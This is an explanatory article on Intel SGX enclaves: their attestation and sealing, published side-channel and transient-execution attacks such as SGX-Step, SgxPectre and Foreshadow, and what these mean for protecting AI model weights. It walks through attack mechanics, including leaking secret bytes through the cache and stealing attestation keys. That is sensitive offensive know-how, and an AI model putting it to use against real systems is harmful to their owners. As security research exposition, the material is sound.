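# Attacks on Intel SGX and what they show about using enclaves to protect AI model weights

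## What an SGX enclave promises and how outsiders check it

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions that lets a program keep part of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with its sixth-generation Core processors for personal computers, where developers used it to protect data such as password vaults and film decryption keys. Intel has since dropped SGX from desktop chips but kept it in Xeon server processors. Intel plans to remove SGX from those too and rely on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolates a whole virtual machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. SGX and TDX are both trusted execution environments (TEEs), which use hardware to isolate code and data from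 the machine's owner or operator.

The move to servers followed demand from cloud companies. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that hosts want to run other parties' workloads without having access to them, and to tell customers that they need not trust the host. AI developers have a similar problem. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are enough to run it, so a developer who sends them in readable form to a cloud host or an outside evaluator lets the recipient run the model freely. With a TEE, the host or evaluator could in principle run the model on its own hardware without ever holding a readable copy.

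### What the processor isolates

A developer splits an SGX application into two parts. The code that handles secrets runs inside the enclave, and the rest runs outside, along with the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Outside code can enter the enclave only through entry points that the developer declared in advance. The enclave's pages sit in a reserved part of memory, which was small on early machines. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to a terabyte on servers with several processors. The processor records which page belongs to which enclave and checks each access against that record. If the operating system tries to read an enclave page, it gets a dummy value.

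The processor encrypts enclave data before sending it to memory. The data is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches, where only access checks protect it.

The operating system still has a good deal of power over the enclave. It loads the enclave, decides when it runs, interrupts it at will and manages its memory pages. Every file and network packet reaches the enclave through untrusted code. Intel warns in its *Developer Guide* for SGX that an attacker can call the enclave's functions in any order with any arguments, or can drop a request to write a file and report success. The operating system can also refuse to run the enclave, since SGX has no defence against denial of service. The enclave's promise is therefore limited to secrecy and integrity, meaning that no outside software can read its memory or change the contents without detection.

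That promise depends on the processor, its microcode (updatable internal code through which Intel delivers many security fixes), the software inside the enclave, and Intel itself. According to *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX Applications* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025), a report for the Estonian company Cybernetica, users have to assume that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel behaves honestly during attestation. Kisand and Randmets add that outsiders cannot prove there are no flaws, because the chips' internals are almost completely opaque.

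### The assumed attacker

Unlike ordinary security measures, SGX does not depend on a trustworthy operating system. *Intel SGX Explained*, a detailed analysis by Costan and Devadas at MIT, describes its setting as a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. Intel tells developers that an enclave stays protected even after an attacker has compromised the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine), the hypervisor, the operating system and the drivers. Because SGX is meant to resist this privileged attacker, an attack that needs control of the operating system still counts against it.

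Intel made two large exceptions. One concerns side channels, which leak information through effects of computation such as timing, memory access or power use. Intel states in its developer guide that SGX "does not provide explicit protection from side-channel attacks" and that dealing with them is "the enclave developer's responsibility". It concedes that someone with access to the platform can see which pages of memory an enclave uses, and suggests fitting sensitive code and data within a single page and using cryptographic code built to resist side channels. This is workable for a short encryption routine but much less so for larger programs. Kisand and Randmets note that data-processing algorithms are often hard to protect in this way, and that the defences can slow them considerably.

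The exception for side channels also became more serious over time. Side channels at first revealed only access patterns, which a careful developer could hope to make uninformative. Van Bulck et al. point out that they later became building blocks for Meltdown, Spectre and Foreshadow, which recover the data itself. Foreshadow destroyed all trust in unpatched SGX machines, however carefully developers had written their enclaves.

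The other exception is physical attacks, on which Intel's statements conflict. On its page for SGX developers, Intel still promises that tapping the memory yields only encrypted data and that SGX thwarts snooping on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. But Intel (2026), a technical paper on memory protection, rates confidentiality against physical attackers as "Partial" and claims no protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of encrypted data. The first SGX design detected tampering and replay even by physical attackers. According to Johnson and colleagues, Intel kept those two protections only against software attackers on large servers, because the full checks used too much memory and slowed performance too much.

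After researchers attacked SGX with a device on the memory bus, Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what enclaves ought to withstand. The objection is a little unfair as a complaint about disclosure, since Intel's engineers had published the limit in 2021, but it holds against the sales argument that enclaves free customers from trusting the cloud operator. The operator owns the building and employs the people who can open the servers, so a customer who isn't protected against physical attacks still has to trust the operator.

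### Remote attestation, step by step

Isolation alone does little for someone at a distance, who cannot tell a real enclave from a program imitating one. Remote attestation fills that gap with a signed statement from the hardware telling a distant party which code is running inside a TEE. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, set out the scheme before SGX reached the market. Suppose a company wants to send a decryption key to an enclave on a rented server. The exchange goes like this:

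1. As the operating system loads the enclave, the processor keeps a log of every page, with its contents, position and security settings. A SHA-256 hash of the log, a 256-bit fingerprint, becomes the enclave's measurement. Changing a single byte of code changes it. The processor compares the measurement with the value in a certificate that the developer signed and will not start the enclave if they differ. It also records a hash of the developer's public key as a second identity.
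2. The company sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys and prepares a reply that contains the public one.
3. The enclave executes an instruction that produces a local report. The report holds both identities, the security version of the processor and a field in which the enclave places a hash of its reply. The processor adds an authentication code, computed with a key that never leaves the machine, so only an enclave on the same machine can check the report.
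4. The untrusted application carries the report to the quoting enclave, a special enclave that Intel supplies. The quoting enclave recomputes the authentication code, and a match shows that the report came from the same machine. It then replaces the code with a digital signature made with the attestation key. The signed result is a quote.
5. The company checks the signature, either itself or through a service that Intel runs, against certificates that lead back to Intel. The check also covers revoked keys and whether the processor has the latest security fixes.
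6. Finally the company compares the measurement and the developer's identity with the ones it expects. It should reject any enclave in debug mode, since debugging instructions can read such an enclave's memory. If all is well, it encrypts its secret to the public key from step 2. The host passes the message along and cannot open it.

The quote identifies the code but doesn't show whether it is any good. Anyone can load an enclave, including one written to attack others, and the hardware will attest to it correctly. In the last step, the verifier must therefore decide which code to trust, and may accept one exact measurement or, more loosely, any version of a given product from a given developer. The accepted code may still have bugs, and the verifier can't tell from a quote whether the operating system is watching which memory the enclave uses.

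All of this depends on keeping the attestation key secret, because anyone who holds it can make unprotected software pass as a genuine enclave. *SGX.Fail*, a 2023 talk by Genkin and Garman on SGX deployments that went wrong, states, "Trust is entirely based on the attestation key".

### From EPID to DCAP

Intel has used two schemes for the signature in step 4. The older one, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), is meant to prevent tracking. If each computer signed quotes with its own ordinary key, websites could compare signatures and follow a user from one service to another. EPID instead uses group signatures, where each processor in a group has its own private key but a single public key verifies signatures from all of them. In the fully anonymous mode, the verifier learns only that some genuine member of the group signed. The quoting enclave creates the EPID key, and Intel's servers certify it.

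When Intel introduced its newer scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), it said that large enterprises and service providers had asked to run attestation themselves. DCAP uses ECDSA, a standard digital signature, and gives up EPID's group anonymity, which matters less for a server in a data centre than for a computer at home. Xeon Scalable servers from the third generation onwards do not support EPID.

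A DCAP quote depends on a chain of keys that begins in the hardware. On a server with one processor, fuses in the chip hold a provisioning root key, and Intel keeps a copy. The processor uses the root key to derive a provisioning certification key (PCK). Intel defines the PCK as unique to the processor or platform, its hardware patch level, and the version of Intel's provisioning certification enclave, the only enclave that may use the PCK. Intel can derive the same PCK from its copy of the root key and issue a certificate for it. On the server, the quoting enclave generates its own attestation key, and the provisioning certification enclave signs that key's credentials with the PCK. The verifier traces the quote to the attestation key, then to the PCK, and then to Intel.

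Servers with several processors need more preparation because all the processors must present one identity. According to Johnson and colleagues, the processors generate random platform keys when an operator first sets them up together, and each processor stores a copy of these keys encrypted with its own hardware key. The platform's provisioning root key then goes to a registration service, which uses it to produce the certificates.

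Intel runs an online service that supplies certificates, revocation lists and data on patch levels. Data centres can keep local copies, which Intel says lets them attest enclaves without depending on its servers. The PCK is derived partly from the machine's patch level, so a machine with a new security fix gets a new PCK and a new certificate. Intel relies on this to restore trust after an attack. In a procedure called TCB recovery, it patches the trusted parts of SGX or TDX, issues new credentials and marks unpatched machines as out of date.

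### Sealing

An enclave's memory is lost when the program closes or the machine hibernates, so the enclave seals any secret it needs to keep. It executes an instruction that returns a sealing key, which the processor derives from a hardware secret and the enclave's identity. The enclave encrypts the data with this key and gives the result to the operating system to store on disk. The same enclave on another machine gets a different key, so moving sealed data to a new server takes planning.

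The developer chooses which identity goes into the key. Sealing to the measurement restricts the data to exactly the same code, so even a version that only fixes a bug can't read it. Sealing to the developer's identity lets later versions read the data. In that case, a security version number lets a newer enclave obtain its predecessors' keys while preventing an old, flawed enclave from obtaining the keys of its replacement.

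The processor keeps no record of which sealed copy of an enclave's data is the latest, so a malicious operating system can give the enclave an old one, an attack called rollback. It can also start several instances of the same enclave on one machine, all of which derive the same sealing key by default. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to this kind of cloning. In one of their examples, a password manager limits the number of guesses, but an attacker who can fork its state can bypass the limit. None of the seven machine-learning projects in their survey was vulnerable to cloning, but an enclave that capped how many queries a user may send to a model would have to guard against the same attack.

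### Caches, shared cores and cancelled instructions

Most software attacks on SGX exploit hardware that an enclave shares with everything else on the machine, such as the processor's caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in lines of 64 bytes. Reading data from the cache (a hit) is much faster than fetching it from main memory (a miss). Access checks stop other programs from reading an enclave's lines, but when the enclave loads a line, it may push out one of the attacker's, which makes the attacker's next read of that data slow. By timing reads across many lines, the attacker can learn which parts of memory the enclave has used.

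Briongos and colleagues used cache timing defensively in CloneBuster, a tool that lets an enclave detect clones of itself. The enclave fills chosen parts of the cache and times its own reads. A clone doing the same evicts the enclave's data, which slows those reads and reveals the clone. The detector reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of up to 0.99, even with a cache-heavy program running in the background.

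Many Intel processors run two threads on one core at the same time, and the threads share the core's innermost cache and some of its internal buffers. Kisand and Randmets recommend switching this feature off.

Transient execution lets an attacker read an enclave's data, not just its memory access patterns. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and runs instructions early, then cancels them if the prediction was wrong. Cancelling the instructions undoes their effects on the program's registers and memory, but not on the cache.

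Suppose an enclave function looks up entry number n in a list of ten, after checking that n is small enough. An attacker calls it many times with valid numbers, until the processor predicts that the check will pass. Then the attacker asks for entry 5,000, which is the location of a secret byte elsewhere in the enclave. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the byte, say 83, and starts the function's next step, which uses the value to pick one of 256 lines in a table, so it loads line 83. When the check fails, the processor cancels everything after it and the function returns nothing useful, but line 83 is still in the cache. If the table is in ordinary memory outside the enclave, the attacker can time a read of each line and learn the byte's value from which read is fast.

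After the first variant of Spectre was disclosed, Intel (2018) told developers that SGX applications would be vulnerable until developers applied mitigations, and that the fix for this variant would come from software rather than microcode.

### Four levels of access

How much an attack matters depends on what the attacker must already control. Research on SGX often considers four levels of control, each giving the attacker more power than the one before.

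| Access | What it allows | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program on the same machine | Running code without special rights, sharing caches and perhaps a core with the enclave | Another customer of the same host |
| Control of the operating system or hypervisor | Scheduling and interrupting the enclave, managing its memory pages, starting further enclaves | The host, or an intruder with administrator rights |
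| Control of firmware | Changing how the machine starts, including its memory configuration and the microcode updates it loads | The host, or someone who has tampered with the machine's start-up software |
| Physical access | Opening the machine and attaching devices to it | Data-centre staff, or a thief |

Intel designed SGX to hold at the first two levels, except against side channels. At the third level, its promise about a compromised BIOS needs a qualification. Johnson and colleagues write that on large servers the hardware cannot detect at run time whether two addresses inside protected memory lead to the same physical location. If they did, one enclave could reach another's data. Trusted firmware has to rule this out during start-up, so users must trust some of the start-up code. At the fourth level, Intel promises only the partial confidentiality described in its 2026 table.

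Another customer of a cloud host has the first of these levels of access, and a remote intruder may work up to the second or third. The host has all four from the start, and a TEE was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the host.

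## Side channels that reveal what an enclave touches

The operating system cannot read an enclave's pages, but it controls which of them are available at any moment. In 2015, before SGX hardware was on the market, Xu, Cui and Peinado showed in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* that this control is enough to reconstruct whole documents. They recorded which pages a program touched, and in what order, and inferred the documents from that record.

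### Page faults

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates using page tables that the operating system maintains. An attacker who controls the operating system can mark a page as unavailable in these tables. When the enclave next uses that page, a page fault interrupts the enclave and gives the operating system control. The attacker records the page, makes it available, marks the previous page unavailable again and resumes the enclave. SGX hides the last 12 bits of the address, so each fault identifies a 4-kilobyte page but not the position within it.

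One page often holds several functions, so a single page fault doesn't reveal which one ran. Xu and colleagues ran their own copies of the target programs beforehand and found sequences of pages, usually two or three long, that occur only when a particular function runs.

They tried the method on Haven, a research prototype for running unmodified Windows programs inside enclaves. Their first target was FreeType, a library that draws text on the screen. Each letter needs different drawing commands, so it causes a different number of faults. They had FreeType draw the whole of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, almost 40,000 words, and recovered the text without error in all ten trials. The attack increased the running time from 5 seconds to 19.

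The attack recovered slightly less from the spell checker Hunspell. Hunspell loads its dictionary into a table in a known order, and looking up a word later touches the same pages as storing it did. With a language model to settle ambiguous cases, the attack recovered 89% of the book's words exactly and another 7% without their prefix or suffix. The third target, an image library, skips some arithmetic wherever a row or column of an image block is uniform. Counting faults therefore shows how much detail each block contains, and putting the blocks together gives a recognisable outline of the picture. Each attack needed only one run of the program.

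The test machine had no SGX, so the timings may not carry over to real enclaves, but the weakness does, because SGX also leaves the page tables with the operating system. Other researchers later found that they didn't need the page faults. Schwarz and Gruss, in *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*, describe how an attacker can get the same information from two bits in the page tables, which the processor sets whenever a program reads or writes a page.

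### Caches

A page contains 64 cache lines, so an attacker who times the cache can see much more detail than one who watches pages. Several groups tried this on SGX in 2017. In *Software Grand Exposure*, Brasser, Müller and colleagues (2017) assumed that the attacker controls the operating system. They used that control mainly to reduce noise, by giving the enclave a core that it shared only with the attacker's program. They let the enclave run without interruption because the defences proposed at the time looked for unusual interruptions. After watching 300 RSA decryptions, they had 70% of a 2,048-bit key, which is enough to calculate the rest. They also attacked a program that indexes human DNA and could tell whether a genome contained a particular repeated sequence, of a kind that forensic laboratories use to identify people.

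*CacheZoom* (Moghimi, Irazoqui and Eisenbarth, 2017) recovered keys for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, from implementations that use lookup tables. It needed as few as ten measurements, while earlier cache attacks had needed hundreds.

These attackers controlled the operating system, but cache attacks don't require that control, so another customer on the same host could carry one out. In *Malware Guard Extension* (2017), the attacking code ran inside its own enclave and spied on a neighbouring enclave that was making RSA signatures. It obtained 96% of the private key from one trace and the full key from 11 traces within five minutes.

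*A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) lists CacheQuote, a cache attack that recovered long-term secrets of EPID, Intel's older attestation scheme. Enclaves also leak information about their branches through another shared component, the processor's branch predictor. Schwarz and Gruss conclude from attacks on the predictor that any branch inside an enclave that depends on a secret reveals the secret.

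### One instruction at a time

An enclave can execute thousands of instructions between two page faults. The CacheZoom team shortened these gaps by modifying the operating system to interrupt the enclave often, as did Hähnel, Cui and Peinado in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*. In *SGX-Step*, Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx (2017) presented an open-source tool that interrupts an enclave after every instruction.

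SGX-Step can interrupt an enclave after each instruction, even though an instruction can take less than one processor cycle and the arrival time of the timer's interrupts varies with a standard deviation of about 70 cycles. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) traced this precision to the page tables. Just before the enclave resumes, SGX-Step clears the bit that marks a page as accessed. The processor must set the bit again before the first instruction can finish, and the slow route it uses added 666 cycles on average, against 27 for an ordinary lookup. The interrupt lands in this long pause, and the enclave advances by exactly one instruction. If the interrupt comes too early, the bit is still clear, so the attacker knows that nothing has run and tries again. In the original tests, more than 97% of interrupts advanced the enclave by one instruction, and the rest did not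 advance it at all.

With this tool, an attacker can count the instructions a program executes. Suppose a program has two branches on the same page, one with four instructions and one with five. Both produce the same page faults, but an attacker who counts the steps between two page changes can tell which branch ran. The count has no noise, so one run is enough, even for a key that the program generates only once. Constable and colleagues describe how an attack called CopyCat used this method to extract complete keys from several popular cryptographic libraries.

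Single-stepping also made other attacks more precise. An attacker can check the cache after each instruction, time each instruction, or stop the enclave exactly when a secret is in use and then start a transient-execution attack. By making the interrupt arrive early, the attacker can hold the enclave at one instruction and measure that instruction as often as necessary. *SEV-Step* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) brought single-stepping to AMD's SEV, and researchers have single-stepped TDX as well.

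### Power readings

Intel processors report their own energy use to software, so measuring it no longer requires an oscilloscope and physical access to the machine. Until late 2020, Linux let any program read the figures. Lipp, Kogler and colleagues found in *PLATYPUS* that the readings differ between instructions and depend slightly on the data, since a number with more 1s in binary takes more energy to process.

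The fastest of these readings updates only once every 50 microseconds, during which the processor runs well over 100,000 cycles. An attacker who controls the operating system can use SGX-Step to hold the enclave at one instruction until the reading changes. Lipp and colleagues recovered an RSA key from an enclave in 100 minutes this way. It was a 512-bit test key, a quarter of the length of the one Brasser and colleagues attacked, and the library was set to process one key bit at a time.

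They also recovered AES keys as an ordinary user of the machine, in 26 hours under quiet conditions and 277 hours under realistic ones. The enclave had to keep encrypting with the same key throughout, because the attack took between 2 million and 16 million measurements, each covering about 16 million encryptions. The attack is therefore a plausible threat to disk encryption, but much less of one to an enclave that uses a key briefly.

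Intel heard of the problem in November 2019, and the fixes came out a year later. A Linux update stopped ordinary programs from reading the power readings, but a malicious operating system could still do so, so Intel used microcode to change the readings themselves. According to eeNews Europe's *Tool attacks Intel chips via power meter*, when SGX is on, the processor now reports estimates from a model instead of real measurements, so that the same instruction should give the same reading whatever the data.

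### Constant-time code

Intel leaves side channels to enclave developers, and their usual remedy is constant-time code, whose memory accesses and branches do not depend on secrets. RSA decryption shows what it involves. The computation raises a number to a secret power, and the simplest method goes through the key bit by bit. For every bit it squares the running result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies. For the key bits 1011 the program does this:

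square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply

Anyone who can tell a multiplication from a squaring can read the key from the sequence of operations. A constant-time version multiplies after every squaring and discards the product when the key bit is 0, selecting the result with arithmetic instead of a branch. Similarly, if a secret determines which table entry the program needs, the constant-time version reads every entry.

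Constable and colleagues, several of whom work at Intel, concede that few developers outside cryptography write such code. They also cite a flaw in Intel's own development kit, whose code for checking text inputs took a slightly different number of steps depending on where a zero byte occurred. Attackers with SGX-Step used this difference to recover full AES keys. Compilers can also introduce leaks into carefully written code. The wolfSSL library had a routine designed to do the same work for every bit of a secret number, but the compiled program still ran a few more instructions in some cases than in others.

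Even flawless constant-time code hides only which instructions run and which addresses they use, while power readings can also depend on the data. Lipp and colleagues used power readings to recover AES keys used by special processor instructions that Intel had added partly to stop timing and cache attacks. Ciphertext side channels, in which an attacker looks for repeated values in encrypted memory, also work against constant-time code because the encrypted values depend on the data.

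### AEX-Notify and the attack on it

Intel eventually built AEX-Notify, a defence against single-stepping that Constable and colleagues designed. It lets an enclave run some of its own code each time the enclave resumes after an interrupt. Intel can add it to many existing processors through microcode, and a remote user can use attestation to check that an enclave has it switched on.

The enclave's handler works out which pages the next instruction needs. It touches those pages so that the processor does the slow lookups in advance, then jumps straight to the instruction. This removes the long pause in which SGX-Step's interrupt used to land. Half the time, at random, the handler also adds a short delay. If an interrupt arrives while the handler is touching the pages, that part starts again. The design is supposed to keep the attacker from knowing whether an interrupt hit the handler or the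 program, and therefore whether the program has advanced.

In tests of the defence, an interrupt hit the intended instruction 4% of the time, or 22% when the attacker also used the most effective form of cache disturbance. At the higher rate, an attacker who has to step through ten instructions in a row would succeed about once in 3.8 million attempts, and couldn't tell which attempt had worked. The defence makes resuming an enclave take 58% longer, but slows the enclave by less than 0.4% overall if interrupts come every million cycles. It does not prevent attacks that use page faults, so an attacker can still track which pages the enclave accesses.

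In *AEX-NStep*, Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell where the interrupts land. They used hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a core, to run a program alongside the enclave. They also turned off the core's caches, which made the enclave 275 to 500 times slower and cancelled much of the benefit of touching the pages in advance. Their program then read a counter of the core's idle cycles, in which the handler leaves a recognisable pattern. A classifier trained on such patterns could usually tell whether the enclave had made progress. When the instructions used memory, about 45% of the interrupts that advanced the enclave advanced it by exactly one instruction. With the fastest instructions, none advanced it by exactly one, but a quarter advanced it by two.

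An attacker can make up for these imperfect steps by averaging over many runs, if the secret stays the same. Dutly and colleagues recovered a six-letter password from an enclave in eight hours, using about 3.5 million interrupts. Without AEX-Notify, the same attack takes 73 interrupts and less than a second.

For secrets that change with each run, the attackers timed interrupts so that an extra one arrived only if the program took the longer of two branches. They used this against wolfSSL's code for ECDSA, a signature scheme that needs a fresh random number for each signature. With one type of key, the code ran about 50 extra instructions when that number was exceptionally large. The attackers watched 922,933 signatures over 5 hours and 42 minutes, picked out 16 that seemed to use such numbers, and calculated the private key from them in another two minutes.

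AEX-Notify makes these attacks thousands of times slower, but an attacker who has a day can still succeed against flawed code. The obvious remedy is to switch off hyperthreading. Intel already recommends this because of related flaws, and a remote user can verify it through attestation. Dutly and colleagues expect this to make their attacks harder, but they warn that other techniques could replace the parts that stop working.

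### Keys and model weights

The main computation in a neural network is already close to constant-time code. Most of the work is multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers that represent the input. In a dense multiplication, the program goes along the first row, multiplies each weight by the matching input number, adds up the products and moves on to the next row. A weight's location in memory depends on its row and column, not on its value.

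A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with two bytes for each weight, fills 32 megabytes, or 8,192 pages. An attacker who watches page faults sees the enclave go through those pages in the same order whatever the weights are. Watching the cache or counting instructions reveals nothing more about the weights, because the program runs the same steps each time. In the RSA example, by contrast, a bit of the key decides whether a multiplication happens. The attacker does learn the shape of the model, such as the number of layers and the size of each matrix.

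This protects the weights less than it seems to, because the enclave also holds keys. If the developer sends the weights encrypted, the enclave needs the key to decrypt them. An attacker who extracts that key, perhaps 32 bytes long, can decrypt the whole file elsewhere. The cryptographic code therefore needs the most care, even though it is a tiny part of the program. Power readings could in principle reveal something about the weights directly, but recovering a 16-byte AES key this way took 26 hours, and the weights are far larger.

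Some models do have access patterns that depend on data. A decision tree branches each time it compares its input with a threshold, so the path it takes reveals its prediction. Jiang, Soriente and Karame (2022), in *On the Challenges of Detecting Side Channel Attacks in SGX*, inferred the predictions of decision trees running in enclaves, gathering a little information in each of many runs to avoid detection. Neural networks can have the same problem if the software skips zeros to save time, much as the image library skipped uniform rows. Skipping zeros among the weights reveals their positions in the matrix, and skipping zeros among the values passing through the network reveals something about the input.

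Language models also look up each word or word fragment of a prompt in a large table. An entry of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up two pages' worth of memory, so page faults could reveal the prompt almost word for word unless the program reads the whole table every time. Mixture-of-experts models also send each fragment to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert has its own pages, so the operating system can see which ones the model chose, and that may reveal something about the topic or language of the input. An attacker who can also submit prompts would learn how the model assigns their fragments to experts, which gives some information about the weights that make those assignments but none about the values inside the experts.

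## Transient reads of enclave memory in SgxPectre and Foreshadow

SgxPectre and Foreshadow, two attacks published in 2018, used transient execution to recover the contents of enclave memory. Page faults and cache timing expose a secret only if it affects which memory an enclave accesses.

### SgxPectre

The Spectre variant described earlier works only on an enclave that checks an index and then uses it in a certain kind of table lookup. *SGXPECTRE Attacks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a different variant, which misdirects the enclave's jumps.

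Some jumps in a program have no fixed destination. When a function finishes, for instance, the processor has to fetch the address to return to, which is slow if the address is in main memory. Meanwhile, the processor predicts the destination from a table of earlier jumps and starts running the code there. On the processors of the time, enclaves shared this table with all other software. An attacker could repeatedly run a jump at a matching address, always to the same destination, until the processor predicted that destination for the enclave's jump too.

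The attacker chooses a fragment of the enclave's own code as the destination, because that code can read enclave memory. The fragment must contain two loads, the first fetching a value and the second using that value as part of an address. Most registers keep their contents when a program enters an enclave, so the attacker can fill them beforehand to choose which secret the first load fetches. The attacker can also direct the second load to memory outside the enclave, which enclave code can read. When the processor determines the true destination, it cancels both loads, but the second has already brought one line of the attacker's own memory into the cache, and the position of that line reveals the value of the secret.

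The loads have to finish before the processor reads the true return address. Chen and colleagues failed at first because the address was already in the cache, so the processor read it too soon. They then used a page fault to pause the enclave just before the jump and evicted the address from the cache while it was paused. The attack requires control of the operating system. The attacker also has to start the target enclave and run a second enclave to mislead the predictor. A cloud host can do all of this.

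The researchers wrote a tool that searches enclaves for usable code fragments. They ran it on enclaves built with Intel's development kit and with two alternatives, Rust-SGX and Graphene-SGX. Each test enclave contained a single empty function, yet the tool found the fragments an attacker needs in all three, because every kit adds its own code. An enclave could therefore be vulnerable even if its developer's code had no flaws.

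Chen and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a Lenovo laptop with a Core i5-6200U processor. When an interrupt stops an enclave, the processor saves the enclave's registers in enclave memory, and the attack read them from there. Reading all 184 bytes took between 7 minutes and an hour, with an average of 6.6 seconds per byte. At that rate, reading a 16-byte sealing key takes less than two minutes. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because its secrets are still in registers and memory while it uses them.

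### Foreshadow

Developers could in principle stop SgxPectre by removing the code fragments it depends on. That defence doesn't work against Foreshadow, because the attacker's own program reads the enclave's memory. Two teams discovered Foreshadow independently. According to the researchers' website, *Foreshadow*, a group at KU Leuven reported it to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a group from the Technion, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and Data61 did so on 23 January.

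*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) starts from Meltdown, an earlier attack that lets an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. The processor raises a page fault on such a read, but vulnerable chips raise it only after passing the data to the instructions that follow. Those instructions can leave a trace of the data in the cache before the processor cancels them.

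Meltdown does not work on enclaves. When a program outside an enclave tries to read enclave memory, SGX raises no fault and replaces the data with a dummy byte in which every bit is 1. The instructions that follow receive only this dummy byte.

Foreshadow avoids the replacement by making the read fail earlier. The processor first looks up the address in the page tables, which the operating system controls. If the lookup succeeds, it then checks whether the address belongs to an enclave and, if so, substitutes the dummy value. Each page table entry has a bit that indicates whether the page is present in memory. If the attacker clears that bit, the lookup ends in a page fault and the processor never reaches the enclave check.

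That would be harmless if the processor also stopped looking for the data, but it still uses the physical address in the page-table entry to search the first-level cache, the small cache closest to the core. In *Foreshadow-NG*, Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) suspect that Intel made the two steps run in parallel to save time. If the cache holds the data, the processor passes the real value to the waiting instructions. Enclave data is unencrypted in the caches, so these instructions receive the secret itself.

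The rest of the attack works as in SgxPectre. Before the page fault takes effect, the waiting instructions use the secret byte to choose which part of the attacker's own memory to load. The attacker's program then catches the fault and times its reads of that memory to find out which part was loaded.

Clearing the bit requires no special rights. An enclave occupies part of an ordinary program's address space, and a program may ask the operating system to withdraw access to its own memory. Van Bulck and colleagues conclude that SGX could not protect secrets even from unprivileged attackers, such as another customer of the same cloud host. But such an attacker has to wait for the enclave to load the secret into the first-level cache.

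Because SGX has limited protected memory, Intel lets the operating system move enclave pages elsewhere in encrypted form and bring them back later. The researchers noticed that the instruction for bringing a page back decrypts the whole page into the first-level cache. A malicious operating system can therefore move any page out, bring it back, read all 4,096 bytes with Foreshadow and go on to the next page, without the enclave executing a single instruction. The attacker can also single-step the enclave with SGX-Step to obtain the register contents at any point in its execution.

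Nothing the developer puts inside the enclave can prevent this. Even AEX-Notify, a defence Intel built later, acts only when an enclave resumes, so it could not have protected a page an attacker read while the enclave was suspended.

Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected all its Core processors with SGX from the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not its Atom processors. Van Bulck and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes in how the cancelled instructions recorded their data could make the attack fail, but once it works, others can repeat it. The blog post *Attack Overview* (2019) describes a run of a public demonstration on its author's computer, which recovered 59 of 64 secret bytes, and adds that the attack often recovers all of them. A few missing bytes do not protect a key, because a privileged attacker can load the same page again and repeat the reading.

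### Foreshadow-NG

When Intel investigated Foreshadow, it found that the underlying flaw, which it named L1 Terminal Fault, also affected software unrelated to SGX. Weisse and colleagues call the two variants that affect such software Foreshadow-NG, for "next generation".

One of them crosses the boundaries between virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own page tables, and the processor normally translates the addresses in them a second time to find the real location in memory, which confines the virtual machine to its own share. If a malicious virtual machine marks a page as absent in its tables, the processor skips the second translation and uses the address as it stands. The attacker can therefore pick any location in the computer's memory and read whatever the first-level cache holds from it, including data that belongs to the hypervisor or to another customer's virtual machine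 on the same core.

In the other variant, an ordinary program waits for the operating system to move one of its pages to disk. The page-table entry left behind may still point to memory that now holds other data, such as the operating system's. The program doesn't control where the entry points, so an attacker has less choice of what to read. Weisse and colleagues confirmed on a Core i7-6820HQ processor that cancelled instructions could read cached data from pages marked as absent.

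Patches for Meltdown had already removed the operating system's memory from the page tables that ordinary programs use. Those patches do not stop Foreshadow-NG, because it works through page-table entries that are invalid. Hypervisors instead had to flush the first-level cache before handing control to a virtual machine. With hyperthreading on, they also had to avoid running their own code on one thread of a core while an untrusted virtual machine used the other.

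### What a stolen attestation key allows

Both research groups attacked enclaves that Intel had written and signed. Chen and colleagues chose the quoting enclave, which signs attestations with a key it stores in an encrypted file on disk. To use this attestation key, the enclave derives its sealing key, decrypts the file and then erases the sealing key from memory. The researchers paused the enclave during the decryption and read the sealing key. The operating system already had the encrypted file, so they could decrypt it and obtain the attestation key. They then produced a valid signature on a quote for an enclave that was not running under SGX.

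Chen and colleagues thought the provisioning enclave, which obtains the attestation key with the help of Intel's servers, was also vulnerable. With Foreshadow, Van Bulck and colleagues extracted secrets from the quoting enclave and the launch enclave, which controls which other enclaves may start. They forged quotes with the stolen attestation key, and Intel's attestation service approved them. Experts who knew SGX in detail wrote the quoting and launch enclaves and took care to erase secrets quickly.

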